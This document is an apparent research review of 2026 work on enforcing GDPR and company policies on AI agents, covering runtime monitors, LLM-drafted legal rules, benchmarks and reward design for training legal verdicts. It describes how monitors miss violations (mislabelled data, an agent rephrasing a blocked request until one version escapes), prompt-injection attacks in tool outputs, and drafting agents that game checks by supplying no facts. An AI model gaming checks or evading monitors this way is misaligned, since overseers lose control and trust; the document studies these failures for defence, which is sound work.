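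The oracle also has the same gaps as the formula. If an agent emailed Ann after she withdrew her consent, the monitor would allow the email and the oracle would find her earlier consent, so the test would record no violation.

As a further check, the researchers gave gpt-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed with the oracle on 88% of them, but on only 71% of those involving consent. This supports most of the oracle's findings, but the check could not detect violations the oracle had missed, because the sample included only those it had found.

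Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in three forms: the Python program that does the blocking, a version in the policy language Rego for auditors, and formulas in metric temporal logic for MonPoly. The Python program agreed with MonPoly on all 400 traces they compared and with the Rego version on all 720. This is good evidence against programming errors but little evidence that the rules capture the law, because the traces came from the same kinds of dialogue, none of which involves a withdrawal, and the three versions would agree even if they all encoded the same incomplete rule.

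The team also switched off one formula at a time. Without the consent formula, all 100 of Shopper's consent violations got through. Without the purpose formula, none of its purpose violations got through. Users rarely have a recorded consent to a purpose the company never declared, so the consent formula blocks the call. The purpose formula mattered most for MedAgent, where 19 of 100 attacks succeeded without it.

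### When the labels are wrong

A real category extractor makes mistakes. To simulate missed data, Kahani and colleagues deleted each category label at random before the monitor could use it, while the oracle kept the correct labels. To measure false alarms, they added wrong labels to harmless dialogues. The ranges below cover the four agents:

| Error rate | Consent violations missed | Purpose violations missed | Data minimisation violations missed | Erasure violations missed | False alarms |
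|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 0% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 0% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 0% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The miss rates for data minimisation are low partly because a call with several forbidden fields escapes detection only if the extractor misses all of them. If the extractor misses each item of data with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a violation involving one forbidden field escapes 10% of the time. A violation involving two, such as a date of birth and an ID number, escapes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The measured 2–3% lies between these values, as expected if most of the test calls contained more than one forbidden field.

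Assuming that the errors are independent probably underestimates how often both fields escape detection. An extractor that doesn't recognise dates written in Polish will probably not recognise ID numbers described in Polish either. If the two errors always occurred together, both fields would escape 10% of the time, the same rate as for a single field. Repeated attempts also make an escape more likely. If the agent rephrases a blocked request ten times, and each version has an independent 10% chance of escaping, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%.

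Consent violations go undetected when the extractor misses the email address, because the formula then does not apply to the event. The deployer could prevent this error without a better extractor. A tool called `send_marketing_email` always uses an email address, so the policy could label every call to it as using one.

Purpose violations stayed at zero because the researchers added errors only to the data categories and left every purpose label correct. The experiment therefore does not measure what happens when C-Trace mislabels marketing as support. Purposes may be harder to label correctly than data categories, since they lack a recognisable form like that of an email address.

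False alarms could be the larger practical problem. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 dialogues contain a violation. At the worst rates measured with a 10% error rate, C-Trace would stop about 9 of the 10 but also interrupt about 1,600 lawful dialogues. Kahani and colleagues recommend using an extractor that misses very little and blocking when a category is unclear. Both would reduce missed violations, but blocking unclear cases would cause more interruptions. FinAssist had no false alarms at any error rate, probably because its policy already allows most kinds of data.

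### Checkers for an organisation's own rules

C-Trace takes its four principles from the GDPR, but the deployer still supplies the purposes, the necessary data and the exemptions from consent. Other checkers from 2026 enforce an organisation's own rules instead of statutes. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2026) compares an agent's behavior with the company's published privacy policy. Several language models read the policy and vote on how to turn it into entries with five parts: the type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the purposes, the recipients and the retention period. As the agent runs, Presidio detects personal data and AudAgent checks each use against the entries. A company whose policy promises little will therefore pass easily. Zheng and colleagues found that many policies have no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers, so AudAgent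 blocks operations on such data even if the policy allows them.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, called PCAS in an earlier version of the paper, which enforces rules written in Datalog, a logic language related to Prolog. FORGE records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, so a rule can forbid an agent to send an external email if both an untrusted document and a secret file contributed to it. C-Trace's formulas cannot express this rule because they contain only the order of events, not which event influenced which. In one test of attacks hidden in tool outputs, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs, provided that it intercepts every relevant action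 and the facts it receives are correct.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translated an airline's customer-service policy into logical constraints. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the facts from the conversation, and a program called Z3 works out whether the call can be consistent with the policy. Of the calls that changed data, about half were invalid without the checker and 29% with it, although the agent also made fewer correct calls. (*Soteria* (2026) applies a similar kind of check to an agent's whole plan before the first step.)

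Z3 blocks a call only if no possible values for the missing facts would make it comply. If the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking and the language model fails to extract when a customer booked, Z3 can choose a booking time that makes the cancellation valid. An early version of the encoding allowed late cancellations even when the booking time was known, because it permitted cancellation within 24 hours but did not forbid it afterward. Winston and colleagues found such omissions by running the benchmark and repaired them by hand.

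## GDPR rules drafted by language models

Robaldo needed about four months to write DAPRECO by hand. A language model can draft a rule for a GDPR article far faster, a process called autoformalization, and several groups tested such drafts in 2026. The drafts often run as programs, but it is much harder to check whether they match the article.

### One agent drafts and four agents check

Nguyen and colleagues divided the work among five agents built on unnamed language models. Given a GDPR article, the drafting agent writes a scenario of 200 to 300 words that ends in a yes-or-no legal question. It also writes a rule for answering the question and a list of facts taken from the scenario. An ordinary program then applies the rule to the facts and returns true or false.

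The rules are in Pythen, a format that Nguyen and Satoh (2026), in *PYTHEN*, designed for people who know Python but not Prolog. A Pythen rule has a conclusion, a list of conditions, the word ALL or ANY, and a list of exceptions. A condition can be the conclusion of another rule, so the rules form a tree. Their example for the right to erasure, in Article 17, looks like this in outline:

```
conclusion: art17_erasure_applicable
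ANY of:     no_longer_necessary, consent_withdrawn, object_to_processing,
            processing_unlawful, child_data_collected
unless:     (for example) the company needs the data for a legal claim
```

The program checks the exceptions first. If one of them holds, the conclusion fails whatever the conditions are.

Four verifying agents then score the sample from 0 to 100:

| Agent | What it checks |
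|---|---|
| Scenario | The story is realistic, fits the article and has enough detail to decide the question |
| Representation | The rule is valid Pythen |
| Logic | The answer follows from the rule and the facts |
| Law | The rule and the facts capture the article |

The drafting agent receives their comments and tries again until the average score exceeds 70. Nguyen and colleagues chose this pass mark as a compromise, expecting people to correct small errors afterwards. But a sample with a legal score of 0 can still pass if it scores 95 for scenario, representation and logic, because the average is then 71.25. A separate minimum for the legal score would prevent this.

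### When nobody states a fact

The program makes a closed-world assumption, so it treats a predicate as not established if it is not among the facts and no rule can derive it. Suppose Ann withdraws her consent and asks an online shop to erase her data. If the facts include the withdrawal and nothing about a legal claim, the program concludes that she has a right to erasure. That is wrong if the shop needs the data to defend a lawsuit that the scenario did not mention. If the facts leave out the withdrawal instead, the program finds no ground for erasure. Garg's `reduce` would have returned the legal claim and the withdrawal as open questions.

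The assumption is reasonable for an invented scenario, since its author decides what is true in it, but riskier with a company's incomplete records.

Predicate names also have to match exactly. Nguyen and Satoh's sample list of facts includes `consent_is_withdrawn`, but their erasure rule has the condition `consent_withdrawn`, a difference a human reader could easily miss. Unless another rule connects the two names, the program treats the consent as never withdrawn.

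Some drafts put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Article 9 forbids processing sensitive data unless an exception applies, and lawyers would presume that none applies until somebody establishes one. One drafted rule instead concluded that no exception applied only if the facts ruled out eight exceptions one by one, with entries such as `no_vital_interests_basis`. If even one entry were missing, the program could not reach that conclusion. The answers were still correct, but only because the facts included all eight entries.

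Nguyen and colleagues also found agents exploiting the assumption. When the expected answer was "false", the agent that extracts facts sometimes supplied none. Every condition then failed, and the program returned the expected answer without testing the rule.

### Which samples people reviewed

From the 400 samples that passed the mark of 70, human annotators selected 120 with high confidence and little ambiguity in their facts and law. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning each reviewed a separate subset and sorted the samples into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed the sorted cases.

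These figures do not give an error rate, because Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 samples were bad. Even if they did, the rate would not apply to all 400, because the annotators picked the clearest ones and the ambiguous remainder may well contain more mistakes. The paper also does not say how many intermediate drafts the agents produced, so readers cannot work out how often a first attempt succeeds.

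Nguyen and colleagues gave each annotator different samples in order to get through more of them, so agreement between annotators cannot be calculated. A strict annotator and a lenient one might have sorted the same rule differently, and the data would not show the difference. The legal expert may have corrected some of these differences, but the paper does not report how often the expert changed a decision. The study can therefore identify kinds of mistake that get past four verifying agents, but it cannot measure how common they are.

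### A medical exception extended to an employer

In one of the bad cases, a German manufacturer called SteelForm introduces compulsory health monitoring for its machine operators after several accidents. It hires an outside occupational health provider, which screens the workers for fatigue and muscle and joint problems and gives them mental health questionnaires. The provider processes the results under medical confidentiality and reports whether each worker is fit, fit with restrictions or unfit.

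SteelForm then connects the provider's platform to its own personnel system. It asks for the details behind the reports, including anxiety scores and medication use, to help plan its workforce. It argues that both organisations are responsible for safety at work and so share one compliance framework.

Article 9(2)(h) allows the use of health data for occupational medicine by health professionals or under their responsibility. This covers the provider's examinations but not a personnel department's use of anxiety scores to plan staffing, and the workers had not explicitly consented to that use. The drafted rule nevertheless allowed SteelForm to store and use the detailed data.

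The mistake was to ask about the health programme as a whole. In outline, a rule with this fault looks like this:

```
conclusion: programme_may_process_health_data
ANY of:     explicit_consent,
            occupational_medicine_by_health_professional
```

The second condition is true because the provider's staff practise occupational medicine, so the conclusion follows. But the conclusion does not specify who may process the data or for what purpose, and the program also applies it to the personnel department. The real rule tree ran without error, and the sample passed the mark of 70. The logic agent was unlikely to find the fault because it applies the same rule to the same facts again.

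Pythen makes this mistake easy because its predicates are fixed strings with no variables. The treatment norm in PrivacyLFP has variables for the sender, the recipient and the purpose, so a program has to evaluate it again for each new recipient. In Pythen, the drafter must write separate predicates for the provider and the employer, or run the rule once for each organisation and purpose. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the mistake to this choice of what to represent, not to a misreading of Article 9.

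### A portability rule that worked

Article 20 gives people the right to take their data to another service. In one of the good cases, Sofia pays for a fitness app called PulsePath and wants to switch to a competitor. She asks PulsePath to give her the data in a machine-readable format and to send a copy directly to the new service. PulsePath offers only screenshots or PDF summaries, refuses the direct transfer, and withholds the "training readiness" scores that it has calculated about her. In plain words, the drafted rule was:

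```
conclusion: the customer has a right to portability
ALL of:     she has asked for a transfer,
            the data is about her,
            the company relies on a contract or on her consent,
            a computer system handles the data
unless:     the transfer would harm other people's rights
```

All four conditions hold, so the program concludes that Sofia has the right. Nguyen and colleagues praise the rule for separating whether the right exists from how the company responds. The conditions don't include PulsePath's offer of PDFs, so a poor response cannot cancel the right. The article is easier to represent than the medical exception because it lists its conditions and the question concerns one company's duty to one customer.

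Even this rule is slightly too broad. Article 20 covers data that a person has provided, which the paper takes to include data the app observes, such as heart rate and running routes. PulsePath calculated the readiness scores itself, but they still satisfy the second condition because they are personal data about Sofia, and no other condition excludes them. The rule correctly determines whether Sofia has a right, but not which data she should receive.

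Another draft for the same article failed. A company may check a customer's identity before sending her the data, but the drafting agent wrote the rule so that the data counted as hers only once the check was complete. If the check was still pending, the program concluded that she had no right to portability.

### The legal structures that failed

Drafts worked best when an article had explicit triggers and the scenario stated the facts that decided the case. Nguyen and colleagues found recurring problems with other structures:

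| Legal structure | Mistake in the drafts | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rights | Weighing interests where the law does not allow it | A company's commercial interest overrides a customer's objection to direct marketing |
| Narrow exceptions | Extending an exception to other people or purposes | SteelForm benefits from an exception for health professionals |
| Omissions | Recording no fact for something that a company failed to do | A company never told its customers who would receive their data |
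| Role-dependent duties | Merging organisations with different duties | One rule covers both the health provider and the employer |

They also had trouble with duties to disclose several things together and duties that depend on the level of risk.

Other mistakes were in the facts. In one scenario, a customer of an online pharmacy orders an asthma inhaler and leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. The drafting agent listed the emails as necessary for the contract and for a legal obligation, which was true only of other processing, such as filling the prescription. The verifying agents accepted this. In another scenario, a company plans to tick its advertising box in advance. The sample's answer, that this would be unlawful, was correct, but its facts described the old design, in which users ticked the box themselves.

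*From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested whether models could recover the tree of rules and exceptions in a statute. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were good at quoting the relevant text, but scores were only about 0.45 out of 1 for identifying the parts of the tree and about 0.24 for connecting them correctly.

### One prompt for Article 6

Some of the same researchers had tried a simpler method a few months earlier, in *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (Zin, Wehnert and colleagues, 2026). They gave each ground for lawful processing in Article 6 to a customised version of ChatGPT-5 once, using the same prompt for every ground. PROLEG, a legal programming language based on Prolog, inspired the design of Pythen.

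The prompt had five stages. The model looked for relevant recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the GDPR), looked for related articles, combined them into one detailed rule, rewrote the rule in if-then form, and translated that into Prolog. The researchers asked for Prolog because models are trained on more Prolog than PROLEG, then converted the result to PROLEG. Lawyers checked the if-then rules, and PROLEG specialists checked the code. In the worked example, a bank customer withdraws consent and the bank keeps using their data for marketing. The program correctly classifies this as unlawful and draws a diagram of the conditions that failed.

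The lawyers found inconsistencies in how the model organised the law. For the consent ground, the model put the duty to prove consent in the main rule but the right to withdraw it in a subordinate rule. It left out the requirement that a request for consent be clear and distinguishable from other matters. It also made compliance with the general principles in Article 5 a condition of the contract ground, although those principles apply to every ground.

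Other mistakes changed the law's meaning. Under Article 7(4), making a service conditional on consent to unnecessary data processing counts against that consent being freely given. The model turned this factor into a rule that such consent is never freely given. It also added a qualification about an "EU legal mandate" that is not in the article.

One of the lawyers' objections is debatable. They thought the model defined "vital interests" too narrowly by limiting them to interests essential for life or physical integrity, because property might qualify too. But recital 46 of the GDPR refers to an interest "essential for the life of the data subject", and the prompt had told the model to consult the recitals. A lawyer who gave more weight to that recital might have accepted the draft.

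Zin and colleagues describe these problems but don't count them, so this study gives no error rate either. When they repeated the prompt, the model sometimes listed slightly different recitals and articles, so two people using the same prompt could start from different material.

### Statutes with known answers

Researchers can measure errors using a benchmark with known answers, but the largest one, *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), contains no privacy law. Its 6,232 questions cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each question comes with the legal text and the facts of a case. A model can answer directly or encode the rules and facts in a Prolog program, which a separate program then runs.

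They tested eight general-purpose models on small sets of especially hard questions. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The best scores out of 100 were:

| Hard questions | By writing Prolog | By answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 44.4 (o3) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Tax, yes or no | 52.7 (Kimi K2) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
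| Baggage fees | 90.8 (o3) | 37.8 (o3) |
| Immigration appeals | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

The scores for amounts and fees are accuracy, and the others are macro F1. Each set has only 28 to 80 questions, so the margins of error are wide, about 16 points either way for o3's tax score. The housing scores also look worse than they are. Guessing on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions would score about 50, so the scores are probably low because the questions were selected from ones that models tend to get wrong.

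Writing Prolog helped most with baggage fees, which require careful arithmetic. It did not help with the yes-or-no tax questions or the immigration appeals. Worked examples in the prompt had unpredictable effects, raising o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5 to 90.8 but lowering its score on tax amounts from 44.4 to 15.2.

Many of the wrong programs ran normally. Dou and colleagues examined questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of these failures came from applying the wrong rule. For tax amounts, the most common cause was wrong facts, such as a mistaken filing status.

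The benchmark's reference programs may also contain wrong rules. Dou and colleagues had a language model write the programs and kept those that ran and gave the known answer. On a yes-or-no question, a program with the wrong rule can easily give the right answer by luck.

Newer models and better tools have raised some of these scores. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, gave models the statute as a searchable file, along with calculation tools. On the hard tax amounts, Qwen3.5-397B rose from 53% to 77% and GPT-5.2 from 30% to 60%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. But these models worked out each answer from the statute and did not have to write a Prolog encoding. Their gains in applying law to a case may not carry over to writing rules that an auditor could inspect and reuse.

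### Nine newer models on the same articles

The best later evidence on the GDPR itself comes from comparing drafts with one another. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine models to formalize ten provisions of EU law, including Articles 6, 9, 17 and 22 of the GDPR. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a tree of conditions ending in a yes-or-no legal conclusion.

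Claude Opus 4.6 then matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a solver searched for every combination of facts on which the two gave different answers. Of the 360 pairs, 304 had enough matching conditions for a useful comparison, and about half of these disagreed on at least one combination. Trees that shared more structure were not much more likely to agree.

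If the law has a single answer to a case and two trees give opposite answers, at least one tree is wrong. The comparison can therefore expose errors without a reference encoding. It probably overstates the practical problem somewhat, since some combinations of facts may never occur. The matching may also contain mistakes, which Vernie and Grabmair could not measure. The models' input was only the text of each provision, without the recitals or guidance that a lawyer would consult.

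Disagreements between the models' drafts can still show a lawyer which sentence of a law is open to more than one reading. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts systems that infer people's race from biometric data. Vernie and Grabmair's solver found a case in which a company sells such a system to the police. Four models' trees classified the system as prohibited and four classified it as allowed, depending on whether the model had read a phrase about law enforcement as a separate exception. Civil-society groups also read that phrase differently from the official guidance.

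Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistake. In a provision on unfair contract terms, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 both mistook one example of a term that was not individually negotiated for the full definition. Comparing their trees would not reveal this error. Nguyen's verifying agents would likewise miss any misreading they share with the drafting agent.

### Agent instructions in Cedar

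Companies also want to turn their own instructions for AI agents into enforceable rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates such instructions into Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services. Cedar allows an action if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. PrivacyLFP combines permissions and restrictions in the same way.

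In this system, Gemini 3 Pro drafts the rules from the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and any policy documents. Cedar's software rejects drafts with invalid syntax, unknown terms or rules that contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checks whether the draft matches the original text, and Gemini 3 Pro revises it.

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on agents that work with simulated medical records. Other researchers had used GPT-5.2 to help write an 88-rule policy for these agents and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their system covered more of the policy, but they do not say how many rules. Claude Opus 4.7 also added constraints taken from the earlier team's software. Of the 29 restrictions that applied during the tests, 14 came from that software rather than the policy text.

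Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to change a record with the benchmark's standard tools, and 79 of 84 with more specialised tools. The researchers take the high rates as a sign of broad coverage, but a hospital would want many of these tasks to succeed, and the published figures don't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. Two of the rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents had little reason to take these steps because the benchmark came without a safety policy. A test in which the agent could respond to a block would show whether it can still do its job.

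*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) checked model-written drafts of 200 invented access policies against an independent reference. A reviewer, either a person or a model, first approves the vocabulary and a separate condition for each requirement. From these, the system calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against those limits for every possible request.

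Settling the vocabulary first addresses the kind of mistake in the SteelForm case. In one example, members of a band may download the band's new album. If the vocabulary records only that someone is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, members of any band can download it, and no later check will find the error. Graus (2026) found a similar benefit in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* when comparing model-written rules with 95 decision models in official use under a Dutch planning law. Specifying the inputs and outputs in advance made the drafts 37% to 54% more similar to the official versions.

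Vatsa and colleagues' method, using GPT-6-Luna, produced policies equivalent to the reference in 178 of the 200 cases, compared with 132 when the model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies were wrong, although the solver had confirmed that each met its calculated limits. In 16 cases, the limits required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. An LLM had written the requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents. The error rate could therefore be higher for a company's own rules or for the GDPR.

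## Training models on legal verdicts: what the reward measures

A language model can also learn to give legal verdicts itself, rather than draft rules for another program to apply as in the last section. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a description of an event and decide whether HIPAA, the GDPR or the EU's AI Act (a 2024 law on AI systems) allows it. In the last stage they used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right verdict. The training program has no information about the law except which verdicts are right, so what the model learns depends on who decided that.

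### From worked answers to rewards

The team started from OpenThinker-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Its developers had made it by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 worked solutions, mostly to math and programming problems.

Hu and colleagues first gave legal cases to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model far larger than OpenThinker, and kept the answers that passed a check for relevance and legal correctness. This left 5,080 answers, each with a chain of reasoning, a list of the parties and data involved, and a verdict. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenThinker to imitate these answers. Copying a stronger model's reasoning in this way is called distillation.

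Finally, the model wrote its own answers to the same cases. A program read the verdict at the end of each answer and gave a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes an answer more likely if its reward was higher than expected, and limits how far the model can change in one step.

### An answer key in place of a statute

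Hu and colleagues call their reward "rule-based", which in machine learning means that a fixed procedure computes the reward, rather than a second neural network estimating it. Each question offers three choices: A for prohibited, B for permitted and C for not related to the law. The procedure compares the model's choice with the answer stored for that case. It uses no legal rules and would work for multiple-choice questions on any subject.

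The paper's formula obscures this slightly, because it gives a reward of 1 if the question and the model's reasoning are together "compliant". *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same university, states explicitly that the model's answer must equal the stored answer to earn the reward.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so a model can earn it with wrong reasoning. In one printed example, a real estate company has no agreement with the other organisations that handle its data, collects data without a legal basis and is slow to delete a person's data on request. The trained model correctly answers "prohibited" and earns a reward of 1, but its reasoning contains a legal error. It cites Article 26 for the claim that organisations processing data together must agree on which is the controller and which is the processor. That article is about organisations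 that are all controllers and must divide their duties.

The example is also easier than a real case, because the description states that the company had no legal basis. Whether a company has one is often the hardest question under the GDPR.

### Where the 6,348 verdicts come from

The cases and their verdicts come from a public benchmark by an overlapping team, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *PrivaCI-Bench*:

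| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | 211 |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | 3,137 |
| AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All | 1,790 | 3,452 | 1,106 | 6,348 |

*Context Reasoner* describes all 6,348 cases as real, but at most 2,673 are. Those 2,673 are the HIPAA cases, which Fan and colleagues collected from American courts for GoldCoin, and the prohibited GDPR cases, which come from online case databases and lists of enforcement decisions. A court or regulator had usually found a violation in those GDPR cases, so their labels have some authority.

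The permitted GDPR cases are invented scenarios and passages from companies' privacy policies. Li and colleagues count the policies as permitted because large companies write them carefully to meet privacy standards. That is a weak reason, because a policy describes what a company says it does, and no authority had ruled on these passages. Summaries of fines also read very differently from privacy policies, so a model that learned to tell them apart by tone would get most of the GDPR cases right without applying any law.

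There were no AI Act cases yet, so the team used an online questionnaire that organisations use to find out how the Act applies to them. They listed 3,000 combinations of answers, took the questionnaire's verdict on each as the label, and had GPT-4o write a story to fit. The questionnaire's decision tree therefore computes each verdict before the story exists, and nobody runs it on the finished story.

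The label can differ from the verdict that the story supports. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the label is "prohibited" because the chosen answers describe a system that performs biometric categorisation and social scoring. GPT-4o's story is about EmotionSense, which reads people's emotions from their faces and bodies for customer service, security and healthcare. The story doesn't mention social scoring. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions, so a careful lawyer might well doubt that EmotionSense as described is prohibited. A model that concluded in training that it wasn't prohibited would get a reward of 0.

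Three authors checked the labels on 30 random cases for each law. They agreed with all the HIPAA labels and about 29 in 30 of the others (96.67%). This is reassuring, but the samples are too small to estimate the error rate precisely. If one label in ten were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain at most one wrong label about 18% of the time.

Many cases also lack facts that the law depends on. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked language models about the GDPR's provisions one by one and allowed them to answer "not sure". It found missing or ambiguous facts in nearly all the test cases. The *Context Reasoner* questions have no such option. A response that requests the user's age scores 0, while a guess scores 1 whenever it matches the label, so training rewards guessing. *ContextLens* combines the separate answers by fixed priorities, for example putting special conditions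 above general principles. The paper reports that this method beats the trained *Context Reasoner* models without any training of its own.

### What each stage added

These are the accuracy scores in percent, with the last column converting them into numbers of right answers:

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average | Right answers out of 1,271 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 | 869 |
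| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 | 1,006 |
| After fine-tuning | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 | 1,119 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 | 1,123 |

*ContextLens*, which used the same GDPR and AI Act test sets, reports that they contain 628 and 600 cases, respectively. The HIPAA test set appears to contain 43 cases, because the scores match 33, 35, 37 and 38 right answers out of 43, and 43 is about a fifth of the HIPAA cases, the share the team set aside for testing.

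Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 17.64 points, from 70.65% to 88.29%, which amounts to 254 more correct answers than the original Qwen model gave. OpenThinker's training in mathematics and programming, which contained no law, accounts for 137 of them, and fine-tuning on R1's legal answers accounts for another 113. Reinforcement learning added four (three on the GDPR, one on HIPAA and none on the AI Act), a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

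The reported 0.93-point gain from reinforcement learning looks larger than it is because the average gives each law equal weight. HIPAA has only 43 test cases, so a single answer moves the average by 0.78 points, which is most of the gain.

The extra answers are also concentrated in the least realistic material. Of the 254, 223 are on AI Act cases, which GPT-4o wrote.

Reinforcement learning did more in other tests. It raised the original Qwen model's AI Act score by 20.34 points without any fine-tuning first, and it added 2.85 points to the fine-tuned model's score on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks. So a model can learn something from the reward, but fine-tuning on the same cases had already produced most of the gain. Among six other Qwen models, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the average score for three and lowered it for three. A better starting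 model also has less to gain. Qwen3-8B scored 85.92% with no legal training and 87.77% after both stages.

A program that answered "prohibited" every time would be right on 78.5% of all the GDPR cases and 76.1% of those in the test set. The original Qwen model beats the test-set figure by 12 points and the trained one by 16. Accuracy alone does not show which cases the trained model still gets wrong. It made 49 mistakes, and if all of them were on the 150 permitted cases, it would be calling a third of lawful conduct unlawful. The HIPAA collection has the opposite imbalance, with only 19 prohibited cases. Its test set probably contains about four of them, too few to measure how well the model detects violations.

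The team also tested whether the models could identify the sender, the recipient, the subject and the type of information in a case, using multiple-choice questions with deliberately similar options. The fully trained model scored 75.33%, against 72.17% for the original Qwen model. This task is close to fact extraction, and the model improved far less on it than on verdicts. A model can evidently learn to give the right verdict more often without getting much better at identifying who sent what to whom.

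*Safety Compliance* removes the imbalance by having DeepSeek-V3.1 write one prohibited and one permitted case for each chain of provisions in the GDPR and the AI Act, so a constant answer would score only about 50%. But each label only records which kind of case the model was told to write. Three doctoral students rated 50 cases for each law and put the cases' agreement with the regulations at about 96%. Rating whether a case fits its regulation is easier than deciding the case without knowing the label.

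### Rewarding the message instead of the verdict

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) describes training a model with rewards based on what it writes on a user's behalf. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), gives the method in full. GPT-4 generated 729 examples, 590 of which were used for training. In each example, a user asks an assistant to send an email or a chat message, and the assistant has a file of personal details. Some details are necessary for the task and others are inappropriate to share, but the file doesn't mark which are which.

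In one example, a student called Emily Johnson wants to ask a tutoring centre about its services. GPT-4 also picked a keyword for each detail:

| Required | Restricted |
|---|---|
| Her name ("Emily") | Her address ("123 Maple") |
| The course ("MATH201") | A relative's illness ("uncle") |
| The difficult topic ("integrals") | Her last exam result ("C-") |

If the response lacks the required layout, with a section for reasoning and one for the message, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is:

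```
reward = (required keywords in the message ÷ all required keywords)
       − (restricted keywords in the message ÷ all restricted keywords)
```

| Emily's message contains | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name, course and topic | 3/3 − 0/3 | 1 |
| Name, course, topic and exam result | 3/3 − 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Name and topic only | 2/3 − 0/3 | 0.67 |
| Everything in the file | 3/3 − 3/3 | 0 |
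| None of these details | 0/3 − 0/3 | 0 |

This solves the problem of the silent agent, since silence earns 0 and a useful, discreet message earns 1. But the formula also lets useful details make up for leaks, which PrivacyLFP does not allow. Telling the centre Emily's exam result lowers the reward exactly as much as failing to name her course.

The training algorithm, GRPO, is a relative of PPO. The model writes several messages for each request, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the message with the exam result gets a higher reward than the others, the model learns to write more messages like it.

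Keyword matching can miss a disclosure altogether. "I nearly failed my last calculus exam" incurs no penalty because it does not contain "C-". Replacing "integrals" with "integration" is harmless but lowers the reward by a third of a point. Lan calls the reward "simple and auditable but coarse". Anyone with the two keyword lists can recompute it for any message, which isn't possible with a neural network's score.

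The lists record what GPT-4 classed as appropriate, based on short descriptions of confidentiality, proportionality and consent. The reward is not based on any statute. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR stops Emily from telling a tutoring centre her own exam result, and a tutor might find it useful. Lan and colleagues reward conduct by standards that a model made up for each example, whereas *Context Reasoner* has labels about the law but rewards only verdicts.

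### Leaks in simulated agent tasks

To see whether the training carried over, Lan and colleagues used PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations in which a model completes a longer task involving software tools. GPT-4o then judges whether the final action, such as an email, reveals sensitive details, and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* summarises the leakage and helpfulness results, and the dissertation adds the leakage among helpful answers. The "prompt" column is for models that received only an instruction to consider whether each detail was appropriate to share:

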